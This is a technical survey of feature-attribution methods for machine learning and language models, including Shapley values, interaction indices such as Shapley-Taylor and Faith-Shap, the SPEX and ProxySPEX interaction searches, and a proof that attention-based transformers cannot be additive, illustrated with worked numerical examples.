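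The proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near the input and any desired score. Suppose a model has one feature, whose current value is 0, the user cares about values between −0.5 and 0.5, and the baseline is the single value 2. Completeness forces the score to be f(0) − f(2). Between −0.5 and 0.5, one model has f(x) = x and another has f(x) = −x. From there, each follows a straight line down to −3 at the baseline. Both models score 3, although one rises at the input and the other falls. Any rule based on the score therefore rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p.

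The construction requires a baseline with some weight outside the range of interest and a class of models that includes the piecewise linear functions it uses. Neural networks built from ReLU units compute such functions, so they meet the second condition. The gradient, which is the model's slope at the input, shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

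A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also compute how often the score has the wrong sign for a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x with n of at least 2. They explain the output at x = 1 and draw a from a standard normal distribution. The proof uses a baseline X with a mean of 0, and the mean of Xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. The slope at the input is positive when a > 1/n, but the score is positive only when a exceeds a threshold that is greater than 2. When a falls between these values, the slope is positive and the score is negative. This happens with a probability of at least 0.28 and less than 0.5. For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and a mean X² of 0.6, the slope is +1 and the score is −0.6.

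To test whether the scores are more informative for trained networks, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They recorded whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually strongly, then tried to predict both from the scores at 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, the gradient and two other local methods (SmoothGrad and LIME) sometimes did much better. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close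 to guessing, so completeness and linearity can't fully explain the failure there.

Each model in these counterexamples is a sum of one-feature functions, so it contains no interactions. The inference fails because those functions are nonlinear between the input and the baseline. A token is either present or masked, so its score can differ from the effect of deleting it only if it interacts with other tokens.

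Bilodeau and colleagues' argument applies to text again when the question is about replacing a word. Suppose an additive sentiment model adds 2 for "good" and 0 for a masked word. "Good" then scores 2 whether the model would add 5 or −5 for "decent", so the score can't be used to predict the effect of replacing "good" with "decent". They say the proof carries over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which would include a vocabulary, but they ran no experiments on text.

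They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. For ten numerical features, they show that if the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time without false alarms. Measuring the effect of deleting a token takes far less computation, only one extra run of the model.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader negative result. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this definition, SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees, nor are gradients about differentiable functions, so the gradient's success in the local test doesn't make it a general solution. They also derive conditions under which explanations become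 informative.

### Relevant features with low scores

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use logic as another standard for judging scores, for classifiers whose features and output are all 0 or 1. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any one member is removed. All other features are irrelevant, and are never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. In OR with both tokens present, both are relevant because each is sufficient alone, even though deleting either one leaves the output unchanged.

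To compute Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva define v(S) as the average output over all inputs that match the actual one on the features in S. In one of their examples, there are four features, and the output is 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. Fixing the first three features guarantees that output, and every other set of features that guarantees it contains those three, so x₄ is irrelevant. Yet x₄ has the largest score, 0.17, while each of the others scores −0.12. This happens because learning that x₄ = 1 doubles the average output if at least one of the other features is unknown. When nothing else is known, the average rises from 3/16 to 3/8, and when the other three are known, it stays at 0.

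A relevant feature can also receive a score of 0. In another of their classifiers, the output equals x₁ if x₃ is 0 and x₂ if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₃ is relevant because x₂ and x₃ together guarantee the output, but its score is 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva first found such cases by searching all functions of up to four features. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that the same problems occur with arbitrarily many features, and they give lower bounds on how many functions have them. For an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score, the bound is roughly the square root of the number of all functions, or about 250 of the 65,536 functions of four features. They describe the bounds as fairly loose, so the true share may be much higher.

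These counterexamples all require interactions between features, unlike those of Bilodeau and colleagues. An additive classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot depend on more than one feature, and that feature receives the whole score.

The Shapley value was never meant to measure relevance in this logical sense. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves mention the criticism that some methods aim to rank features, not to select a sufficient set. The score of 0.17 for x₄ correctly reports how much learning that feature changes the average output, averaged over all orders, so "refutation" is too strong a word for what the examples prove about the formula. But the usual reading of the scores still fails, even without the logical definition of relevance, because the feature with the highest score is the only one with no deletion effect. If x₄ becomes unknown while the others stay fixed, the output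 remains 0, whereas if x₁ becomes unknown, the average output rises to ½. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers further criticisms and adds that the scores don't correlate with the information from adversarial examples, which are small changes that flip a prediction.

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes a new definition of the scores that avoids all the known bad cases. However, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no measure that respects relevance can be computed efficiently in general.

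### Guarantees for additive models with interactions

Sufficient sets are a kind of explanation, and interactions make them harder to find. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study this in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* for neural additive models, which run a separate small network on each feature and sum the results. They look for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction while the other features vary within a fixed distance of their current values.

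When features don't interact, their effects can be bounded separately. If each feature can vary independently, one can calculate the most that each could move the total towards the opposite decision, then let features vary one by one, starting with those that could move it least, until the prediction is no longer guaranteed. Earlier work had shown that the number of verification queries (proofs that a prediction holds throughout a range of inputs) grows only linearly for such models.

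Refaeli and colleagues add terms that depend on several features at once:

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T), summed over chosen groups T of features

When features interact, the harm from freeing one depends on which others are free. Finding a smallest sufficient explanation is then provably Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted neural networks, even when each term involves at most a fixed number of features. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the number of verification queries needed grows exponentially in the worst case. A model can therefore be a readable sum of small terms without there being an efficient way to find its smallest sufficient explanations.

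They also prove that two restrictions make the problem manageable again. One is to require a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if a free feature takes different values in different terms. Suppose x₂ appears in two terms, which contribute −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is always 1, so the prediction is safe with x₂ free. The stronger guarantee still fails because it also covers the impossible case where both terms contribute −2. Any set that meets the stronger guarantee is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

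The other restriction requires the model's interacting features to fall into small groups that don't interact with one another. The method then finds the smallest sufficient sets in the ordinary sense. On nine tabular datasets, these sets were smaller on average than those from two greedy searches. On the German Credit data, they contained 31% of the features, compared with 66% and 55% for the greedy searches. The guarantees apply to predictions, not token scores, and the tests included no text.

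### Interactions that all have the same sign

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that the Shapley value is a reasonable allocation only if interactions are never negative. They start by writing a token's score as its effect on the empty input plus a weighted sum of its interactions with each other token. They measure each of these pairwise interactions in every context T, as the change in one token's effect when the other joins:

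I_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

A game is convex if a player never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. Chang and colleagues prove that a game is convex exactly when every interaction I_ij(T) is non-negative. In a convex game, the Shapley value belongs to the core, the set of divisions in which no subgroup receives less than it could earn alone, so every player has a reason to join and dividing the full total makes sense. Chang and colleagues argue that when interactions are negative, the efficiency axiom forces some players' scores too low.

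Their example is the function max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈), where each x is 1 if the player is present and 0 otherwise. Player 8 can produce 7 alone and player 4 only 4, but the Shapley values are 2.5 for player 8 and 3.25 for player 4. Each half of the function works like the shared taxi. Player 8 splits the first 6 equally with three other players and gets the remaining 1, while player 4 splits only the first 1 with three others and gets the remaining 3.

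Chang and colleagues propose replacing every negative interaction with 0, which gives player 8 a score of 7 and player 4 a score of 4. The new scores no longer sum to the output. Chang and colleagues tried the method on a BERT model that classifies film reviews, highlighting the top 20% of tokens. In one negative review, ordinary Shapley values picked out only "hardly be", while the new method highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The longer phrase is easier to understand, but that doesn't establish which words the model needed.

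Whether 2.5 is too low depends on whether the score should reflect the effect of deleting a player or what the player can do alone. Removing player 8 lowers the total by only 1, because another player can supply 6, while removing player 4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley values rank these deletions correctly, and the new scores reproduce what each player can do alone. *Feature Importance* asks whether a variable with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. Here, player 4 has 1.3 times the Shapley value of player 8, but three times its deletion effect and 0.57 times its solo effect, so the ratio of their Shapley values matches neither.

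The proposal's scores also depend on which class the analyst explains. For positive sentiment, "not good" has an interaction of −4, which the method drops, leaving 0 for "not" and 2 for "good". For negative sentiment, all the outputs change sign, so the interaction becomes +4 and the method keeps it, giving 2 to "not" and 0 to "good". Ordinary Shapley values would only change sign between the two classes. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that removing negative interactions can misrepresent a variable when decreases in the output are meaningful, as in regression.

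Their theorem about convexity does provide a useful inference. If no interaction is negative, a token adds least to the empty input and most to the rest of the full prompt, so

effect alone ≤ score ≤ loss when deleted

If no interaction between tokens is negative, a positive score guarantees that deleting the token lowers the output by at least that score. If no interaction is positive, the score is instead an upper limit on the drop. AND is an example of the first case and OR of the second. It is hard to know whether either condition holds, because checking directly requires the model's output for every subset of tokens.

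### Monotonicity in financial text

Knowledge of a subject can sometimes replace such a check. For instance, an analyst may be confident that "strong" never makes an earnings report sound worse than no adjective at all. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) prove what follows from such assumptions for baseline Shapley values, which replace each absent phrase with a neutral one or with nothing. If a phrase never lowers the output in any context, its score is not negative. If one word always gives at least as high an output as another in the same position, its score is at least as high. For two phrases in the same sentence, if keeping the first and replacing the second with its neutral version always gives at least as high an output as the reverse, the first phrase's score is at least as high as the second's.

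These results hold because the score is an average of differences, which is non-negative if every difference is. Chen and Guo also prove that one can compare the same feature across two models if it has a larger effect on one of them in every context. They show that this doesn't extend to different features in different models.

Chen and Guo illustrate the theorems with FinBERT, a language model for financial sentiment whose output here runs from −1 to 1. In a sentence about a company's strong earnings, "strong" scores 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. When "stable" replaces "strong", it gets a lower score, 0.57, as expected, but the score of "earnings" rises to 0.34. Chen and Guo attribute the rise to an interaction between "stable" and "earnings".

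The theorems support inferences from a model's behaviour to its scores, but not the reverse. Chen and Guo make the reverse inference in an example about Tesla, where "gross margin" scores 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04. They cite monotonicity to conclude that gross margin matters more, but the scores prove only that "earnings" doesn't have the larger effect in every context. Monotonicity applies only when one token does have the larger effect in every context, and "not good" doesn't meet that condition.

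One of their examples includes all four outputs of a real two-token game, so readers can check the assumptions. A classifier built on the language model BART estimates the probability that the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" describes a technology company or a finance company. The full sentence gives one output, and deleting "AI", "lending" or both gives the other three.

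| Class | Neither word | "AI" only | "lending" only | Both | Score of "AI" | Score of "lending" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.22 |
| Finance | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.33 | −0.31 | 0.48 |

"AI" raises the technology probability and lowers the finance probability, with or without "lending". "Lending" does the opposite, with or without "AI". The signs of all four scores therefore reliably show the direction of each word's effect. Their sizes are less reliable because the words interact, by −0.07 for technology and −0.36 for finance.

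### From possible failures to actual ones

A single counterexample can prove that an inference is unsafe in general, but it can't show how often the inference fails on the prompts people use. Estimates of the failure rate depend on which functions are considered and how they are weighted. Bilodeau and colleagues' figure of at least a quarter assumes normally distributed coefficients in a family of polynomials. Huang and Marques-Silva's bounds give every Boolean function equal weight, although training doesn't produce functions at random. A proof about transformers can narrow the class of models, but the size of the interactions on a real prompt still has to be measured.

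Even within one sentence, one token's score may be close to the effect of deleting it while another's is not. In the "AI lending" example, deleting "AI" lowers the technology probability by 0.51, close to its score of 0.55. Deleting "lending" lowers the finance probability by only 0.30, although its score is 0.48. The same theorems apply to both classes, so the model's outputs are needed to tell which score is close to the deletion effect.

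## Scores that include interactions

Two games that differ only in their interactions can have the same token scores. One remedy is to also score pairs of tokens, and perhaps larger groups. Game theorists and machine learning researchers have proposed several rules for this, called interaction indices. For "not good", all the indices described here give the pair a score of −4. They give different scores when tokens interact in groups larger than those being scored.

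### Four interaction indices

The indices build on the pairwise difference used earlier to discuss negative interactions, v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S). This is the pair's dividend when S is empty, but in a longer prompt it varies with S. For "not" and "good", it may be −4 when no other word is present but close to 0 when "only" is present, since "not only good" is still praise. An index has to combine these values into one score per pair. It also needs a maximum order d, the size of the largest group that gets a score, and a way to handle interactions above that order. All four indices satisfy the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms, extended to groups.

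Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published the Shapley interaction index in 1999. The index treats a pair of tokens as one block, places the block in random order among the other tokens, and averages the pairwise difference over the sets that come before the block. This average equals the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always present, minus its value in a game where j is always absent. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) defines the index by this equality, known as the recursive axiom, together with the three axioms above and the condition that single tokens keep their Shapley values. That condition rules out efficiency, because the token scores already sum to v(N) − v(∅) before the pair scores are added. For "not good", the index gives −2 for "not", 0 for "good" and −4 for the pair, which sum to −6, although the output changes by −2. A larger group T of t tokens adds m(T)/(t−1) to the score of every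 pair inside it.

Bordt and von Luxburg restore efficiency with n-Shapley values, where n is the maximum order, not the number of tokens. The largest groups keep their scores from the Shapley interaction index, and the method corrects the scores of smaller groups. At order two, it subtracts half of every pair score from the score of each token in the pair. "Not" then scores −2 + 2 = 0 and "good" scores 0 + 2 = 2, which are their dividends. Each step to a higher order adds another correction, weighted by the Bernoulli numbers (1, −½, ⅙, 0, …) to keep the total right.

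*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) keeps efficiency and adds an axiom called interaction distribution, under which a group larger than the maximum order contributes nothing to groups smaller than that order. When the maximum order is two, a single token's score is therefore its own dividend. Each pair's score is its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every larger group that contains it.

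Faith-Shap, from Tsai and colleagues, extends the regression behind the Shapley value. The fitted function has a term for every group of up to d tokens, and its value for a set S is v(∅) plus the scores of all the groups inside S. The weights are unchanged, and the fit must still be exact for the empty and the full input. The fit spreads interactions among more than d tokens over all the scores to minimize the weighted errors. Tsai and colleagues prove that only these weights give a best fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Weighting all subsets equally gives a related index, Faith-Banzhaf, which doesn't satisfy efficiency.

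For pairs at order two, the difference between the indices is which contexts count most. In a ten-token prompt, each of the other eight tokens may be present or absent.

| Index | Weight when no other token is present | When four others are present | When all eight others are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, 2-Shapley values | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 20% | 11% | 2% |
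| Faith-Shap | 5% | 15% | 5% |

The pairwise difference in the last column is enough to show how two words interact in the prompt as written. Computing it takes four runs of the model and doesn't require an interaction index.

### Three tokens that work only together

Suppose a classifier that looks for illness outputs 1 if all three tokens of the idiom "under the weather" are present and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero dividend is 1, for the three tokens together. If the maximum order is two, no score can represent this dividend directly.

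| Index | Each token | Each pair | Sum of all scores | Implied output for two tokens (true output 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | none | 1 | 2/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 7/6 |
| 2-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |

Shapley-Taylor divides the 1 equally among the three pairs. For 2-Shapley values, each pair score is ½, the average of the pairwise difference without the third token (0) and with it (1). Each token's individual score is its Shapley value of ⅓ minus half the sum of its two pair scores, or ⅓ − ½ = −⅙. Faith-Shap produces the same scores by regression.

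The single-token scores are −⅙ because the three pair scores add up to 1.5 and all the scores must sum to 1. They are easy to misread as showing that tokens lower the output, but no token ever does in this game, and each token alone gives exactly 0. Although it produces these negative scores, Faith-Shap fits the model more closely than the other two methods. Its squared errors over the six partial inputs sum to 1/6, compared with 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 5/3 for ordinary Shapley values. It also comes closest on deletion. Removing one token from the full input lowers the output by 1, and the fitted functions imply drops of 5/6 for Faith-Shap, 2/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/3 for ordinary Shapley values.

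The scores in every efficient index sum to 1, but the axioms that single out the Shapley value no longer give a unique answer once pairs also get scores. By symmetry, every token gets the same score x and every pair the same score y, and efficiency requires only that 3x + 3y = 1. Setting x to 0 gives Shapley-Taylor, −⅙ gives Faith-Shap, and ⅓ gives the ordinary Shapley value, with a score of 0 for each pair. Choosing x takes an extra condition, such as interaction distribution or the best fit, and neither follows from the idea of a fair division. The construction of Shapley-Taylor also involves a choice, because it averages over random orders of the tokens, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that averaging over some other distribution of orders would keep the correct total too.

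Faith-Shap and 2-Shapley values no longer match when there are four tokens. If the output is 1 only when all four tokens are present, Faith-Shap gives −1/5 to each token and 3/10 to each pair, 2-Shapley values give −1/4 and 1/3, and Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and 1/6.

The choice of index stops mattering when the maximum order is high enough. At order three, all the efficient indices give the three-token game a score of 1 for the triple and 0 for everything else. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the dividends if a model has no interactions above the chosen order. Disagreement among them on a prompt is therefore evidence of higher-order interactions that the scores can't show.

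Tsai and colleagues defend their index, Faith-Shap, with a game of 11 people. A person working alone scores 0. In any larger team, each person adds 1 to the team's total and each pair subtracts p. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to define the game. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because that is what a person scores alone, and divides the full team's total of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair therefore gets +0.1, as if people helped each other. With p = 0.2, the full team's total is 0 and so is every Shapley-Taylor score.

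The example is a good reason to prefer Faith-Shap for predicting what a model does with part of its input. It is a weaker reason to think the Shapley-Taylor scores are wrong, since 0 correctly measures what one person can do alone.

### SPEX and its search for interactions

With n tokens, the number of groups of up to d tokens grows roughly as n^d. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 groups of up to two tokens and about 79 million of up to five. Methods that score each group separately soon become too slow, and the exact formulas also require the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter and designing the masks to find them.

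They write the value function as a sum of Fourier terms instead of dividends:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T), summed over all sets T

The coefficient F(T) is added when S contains an even number of the tokens in T and subtracted when it contains an odd number. For "not good", F is 1 for "not", −1 for the pair and 0 for everything else. On the full input, "not" and the pair each contribute −1, which gives the correct output of −2.

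A complete set of coefficients can be converted into any of the indices. For token i, the Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over the sets T that contain i and have an odd number of tokens. The coefficient of the pair in "not good" therefore affects neither token's Shapley value. Kang and colleagues chose this form because it is robust to noise. Computing a dividend requires adding and subtracting the outputs for every subset of a group, so small errors can accumulate. An earlier algorithm that searched for dividends directly failed in practice for this reason.

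The search starts with a batch of masks, 256 in the experiments, that follow a randomly chosen regular pattern. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every coefficient of the full function appears in exactly one sum. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient.

Such a sum gives the size of the coefficient but not which tokens it belongs to. To identify them, SPEX repeats the batch with a chosen set P of tokens flipped in every mask, so that present tokens become masked and masked tokens become present. F(T) keeps its size, but its sign changes if T and P share an odd number of tokens, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even.

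Flipping the tokens one at a time would identify T, but it would take n repetitions. SPEX instead chooses its flips using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in data transmission. The receiver computes a few parity checks to work out which bits arrived wrong. SPEX identifies the tokens of T in the same way, treating them as the wrong bits. The number of flips needed to identify any group of up to t tokens grows only as t·log n, and Kang and colleagues set t to 5.

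SPEX runs the procedure with three different random patterns, because coefficients that share a sum under one pattern will probably fall in different sums under another. Whenever it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums that include it, which may leave another coefficient alone in its sum. It repeats this until it finds no new coefficients. The coefficients it has found make up a surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the model's outputs on masked versions of the prompt.

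SPEX fails if an important group has more than about five tokens, or if many coefficients are large, because the large coefficients then fall into the same sums. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail without sparsity and leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

Whether a model has "few interactions" also depends on whether they are expressed as dividends or as Fourier coefficients. An AND of ten tokens has a single non-zero dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. Random masks keep each token half the time, so all ten appear together in only one of every 1,024 masks on average, and a model that responds only to the complete phrase looks almost constant. A parity of five tokens, by contrast, has 31 non-zero dividends but only one non-zero Fourier coefficient besides the constant.

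### ProxySPEX and nested interactions

For a 100-token prompt, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to learn interactions up to order five. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that they get equally good surrogates from about a tenth as many runs. Their method further assumes that interactions are nested, meaning that when a group of tokens matters, most of the smaller groups inside it matter too.

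ProxySPEX draws masks at random, runs the model on them, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each split in a tree depends on whether one particular token is present. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without running the model again.

The calculation works upwards from the ends of the branches. A tree for "not good" might branch on "not" and then on "good". When "not" is absent, adding "good" changes the output from 0 to 2, which gives a constant of 1 and a coefficient of −1 for "good". When "not" is present, adding "good" changes the output from 0 to −2, which gives a constant of −1 and a coefficient of 1. Averaging the two branches gives 0 for the overall constant and 0 for "good". Half the difference between the branches gives 1 for "not"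 and −1 for the pair, the same coefficients as before. ProxySPEX adds up the results over all the trees, keeps the largest coefficients, and can refit them to the original outputs.

Nesting matters because the fitting procedure grows a tree one split at a time, each time picking the token that best separates high outputs from low ones. In "not good", it can start with "not", which lowers the output on average, but with parity it has no useful first split, because neither token changes the average output until the other is known. Butler and colleagues tested trees on artificial functions made of ten random groups of five tokens and no smaller groups, and the trees did badly. SPEX doesn't rely on nesting, so it would suit such functions better if the extra runs were feasible.

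Butler and colleagues found evidence that real interactions are nested. They ran SPEX on examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until the surrogate had an R² above 0.9, meaning that it reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the model's outputs over masked inputs. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one token at a time from its group and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true for more than 80% of the smaller groups.

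This measure is generous, because every individual token on the list counts as fully nested as long as the constant is there too. In an example from Butler and colleagues, a list with the constant, token 1, token 2 and the pair of tokens 1 and 3 scores 7/8, although token 3 is not on the list by itself. A stricter count, which requires every smaller subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew longer, but they report that it still strongly supported nesting.

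Both methods are fitted mainly to prompts with about half the tokens missing. With 100 tokens, a random mask almost always keeps between 35 and 65 of them. A high R² on such masks means that the surrogate approximates the model well on heavily masked text, but the effect of removing one word from the intact prompt can still differ from what the surrogate predicts.

### Faster exact scores for short inputs

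For short inputs, an analyst can run the model on every subset of tokens and then compute the scores exactly. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the score computation for Faith-Shap. Each score is the group's own dividend plus a weighted sum of the dividends of larger groups, and the weights depend only on how many tokens the groups contain. The algorithm can therefore go through the tokens one by one while keeping just two running counts, the size of the scored group and the size of the larger one. Kim and Lee express this as a tensor train, which replaces one large table of weights with a chain of small tables. An earlier method did the same for Shapley-Taylor, which needs only one count.

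On a credit dataset with 20 features, which has about a million subsets, the method computed all scores up to order three in about eight seconds. The exact mode of the SHAP-IQ software ran out of memory at 16 features, and a direct implementation of the formula took more than an hour. These times exclude running the model, which is most of the computation in explaining a language model. The method needs the model's output for every subset, so a 20-token prompt requires about a million runs before the calculation can begin. Kim and Lee put the practical limit at about 25 features.

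### Attributing the attributions

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, explain a token's score by measuring how each of the other tokens influences it. For a token i, they define a new game among the other tokens, in which the value of a set S is the score i receives when only i and the tokens in S are present. The Shapley value of token j in this game is its meta-attribution, the influence of j on i's score. The score i receives alone plus the influences of all the other tokens equals i's original score.

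This adds information that the zero for "good" omits. On its own, "good" scores 2. When "not" is present, "good" scores 0, so the influence of "not" on the score of "good" is −2. "Not" scores 0 on its own and −2 when "good" is present, so the influence of "good" on the score of "not" is also −2. The two influences add up to the interaction of −4. Baniecki and colleagues prove that whenever the original scores are Shapley values, the two influences between a pair of tokens sum to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score at order two.

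They present direction as the main advance over earlier indices, but for Shapley values it adds no information, because two tokens always influence each other's scores equally. Shapley values therefore can't show a linguist that "not" acts on "good" rather than the reverse. Methods based on a model's internal gradients can give unequal influences. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂², multiplying each input by its gradient makes the influence of x₁ on the score of x₂ twice as large as the reverse. That asymmetry comes from the square in the formula and how gradients treat it, so it reflects the scoring method as much as the model.

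Baniecki and colleagues also applied the idea to Gemma 3, a language model from Google, using scores from AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the network's layers. In a prompt about a chest scan, "pulmonary" received a higher score when "embolism" was present, but removing "pulmonary" would have raised the score of "embolism". They describe the language experiments as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts. The results show how AttnLRP scores depend on the words present. A separate test would be needed to show whether the model's answer depends on those words in the same way.

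### Rescaling the output

The increasing transformation that She proposes is meant to remove interactions instead of scoring them. The method for finding it, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, gives each player one number and alternates between two fits. It finds the non-decreasing curve that best matches the current numbers, then holds that curve fixed while it refits the numbers and sets all but a chosen quantity of them to zero. It also fixes the sum of the numbers' squares at 1, because otherwise a curve that sends every output to zero would fit perfectly.

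In the shared taxi example, the separate fares are 10 and 6 and the joint fare is 10. Raising each separate fare to the tenth power, adding the results and taking the tenth root of the sum gives 10.006. This is close to the joint fare, so the separate fares can serve as the scores. A higher power brings the total still closer to 10.

She designed the method to explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset rather than a single prompt, and tested it on simulations and tabular data, not on language models. One test used records of prostate cancer patients. There, v(S) measured how well a regression on the predictors in S accounts for tumour volume. Ordinary Shapley values ranked invasion of the seminal vesicles third, with more than 10% of the total importance, while the rescaled scores gave it almost none. She considers the low score correct because standard variable-selection methods also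 discard this predictor, and its p-value in the full regression is 0.6. But that p-value reflects what the predictor adds once all the others are known, which is a deletion effect. The rescaled score's better agreement with that effect in this test doesn't make the Shapley value a wrong division of the total.

Rescaling can't make games such as "not good" or AND additive. Where it works, the scores add up on the new scale, so readers also need the curve relating the two scales to interpret the scores in terms of the original output.

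### More numbers to read

A ten-token prompt has 10 token scores, but 55 scores up to order two and 175 up to order three. The sparse methods report fewer, but still many. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full set on their sentiment and captioning tasks. They concede that interactions are harder to understand than token scores, and Kang and colleagues say that reviewing them by hand can be slow. Baniecki and colleagues also mention the burden on the user.

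The individual numbers are also harder to interpret. In an order-two explanation, a single token's score may be its effect on the empty input, as in Shapley-Taylor, or a regression coefficient that matches no output of the model, like the −⅙ in the three-token game. A Fourier coefficient describes how the model's output differs between even and odd numbers of tokens from a group, which few readers will find intuitive. Dividends are more familiar, but converting to them makes the list longer, because one coefficient for five tokens can contribute to the dividends of all 31 groups those tokens can form.

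As a compromise, Bordt and von Luxburg offer a chart with only one bar per token. Each bar is divided into segments by order, and every interaction is split equally among the tokens involved. The signed segments of a bar add up to the token's Shapley value. For "good" in "not good", the bar would have a segment of +2 for the word itself and one of −2 for its interactions with other words, while its Shapley value would be 0. The chart therefore shows effects that cancel between orders. It doesn't show which other word is responsible, and interactions of the same order can still cancel within a segment.

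## Whether a transformer can be additive: a proof and tests on artificial data

If a language model were additive on every prompt, each token's score would equal its effect and every interaction score would be zero. Almost all language models are transformers, whose design limits what they can compute. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer without information about word positions can't be additive, apart from trivial exceptions. They conclude that additive explanations cannot describe transformers accurately. The proof is correct, but it covers a narrower case than this conclusion.

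### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer represents every token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors over several layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens. For token i, an attention head compares i with each token j that it can see, which gives a number s_ij. The softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

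The head then outputs Σ_j α_ij·u_j, where u_j is a vector computed from token j. The weights α_ij are positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average, and adding a token reduces the weights of the others. A small neural network processes this average together with the vector of token i. To classify a text, BERT uses the first token's final vector, and GPT-2 uses the last token's.

### Repeating one word

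Leemann and colleagues consider additive models of the form

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

where a token's weight may depend on its position. Suppose that "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 in every position. The output then rises by 1.5 with each repetition of the word.

In a transformer with one layer and no position information, k copies of "perfect" all have the same vector. They therefore have the same u, and the numbers s_ij are all equal, so the softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k. The head outputs k · (1/k) · u = u for every k. The small network also receives the vector of one copy of "perfect", which doesn't depend on k either, so its output is the same for one copy as for ten. In the additive model, the outputs for j − 1 and j copies differ by the word's weight in position j, so the two models can agree only if that weight is 0. This rules out every additive function except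 constants and functions of the first token alone.

More heads don't help, because each one returns its own u. More layers don't help either. The first layer turns identical vectors into identical vectors, which are the same for every length, so the same is true of the second layer's input, and so on up to the last layer. In models like GPT-2, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the weights at position i are 1/i, but they still sum to 1.

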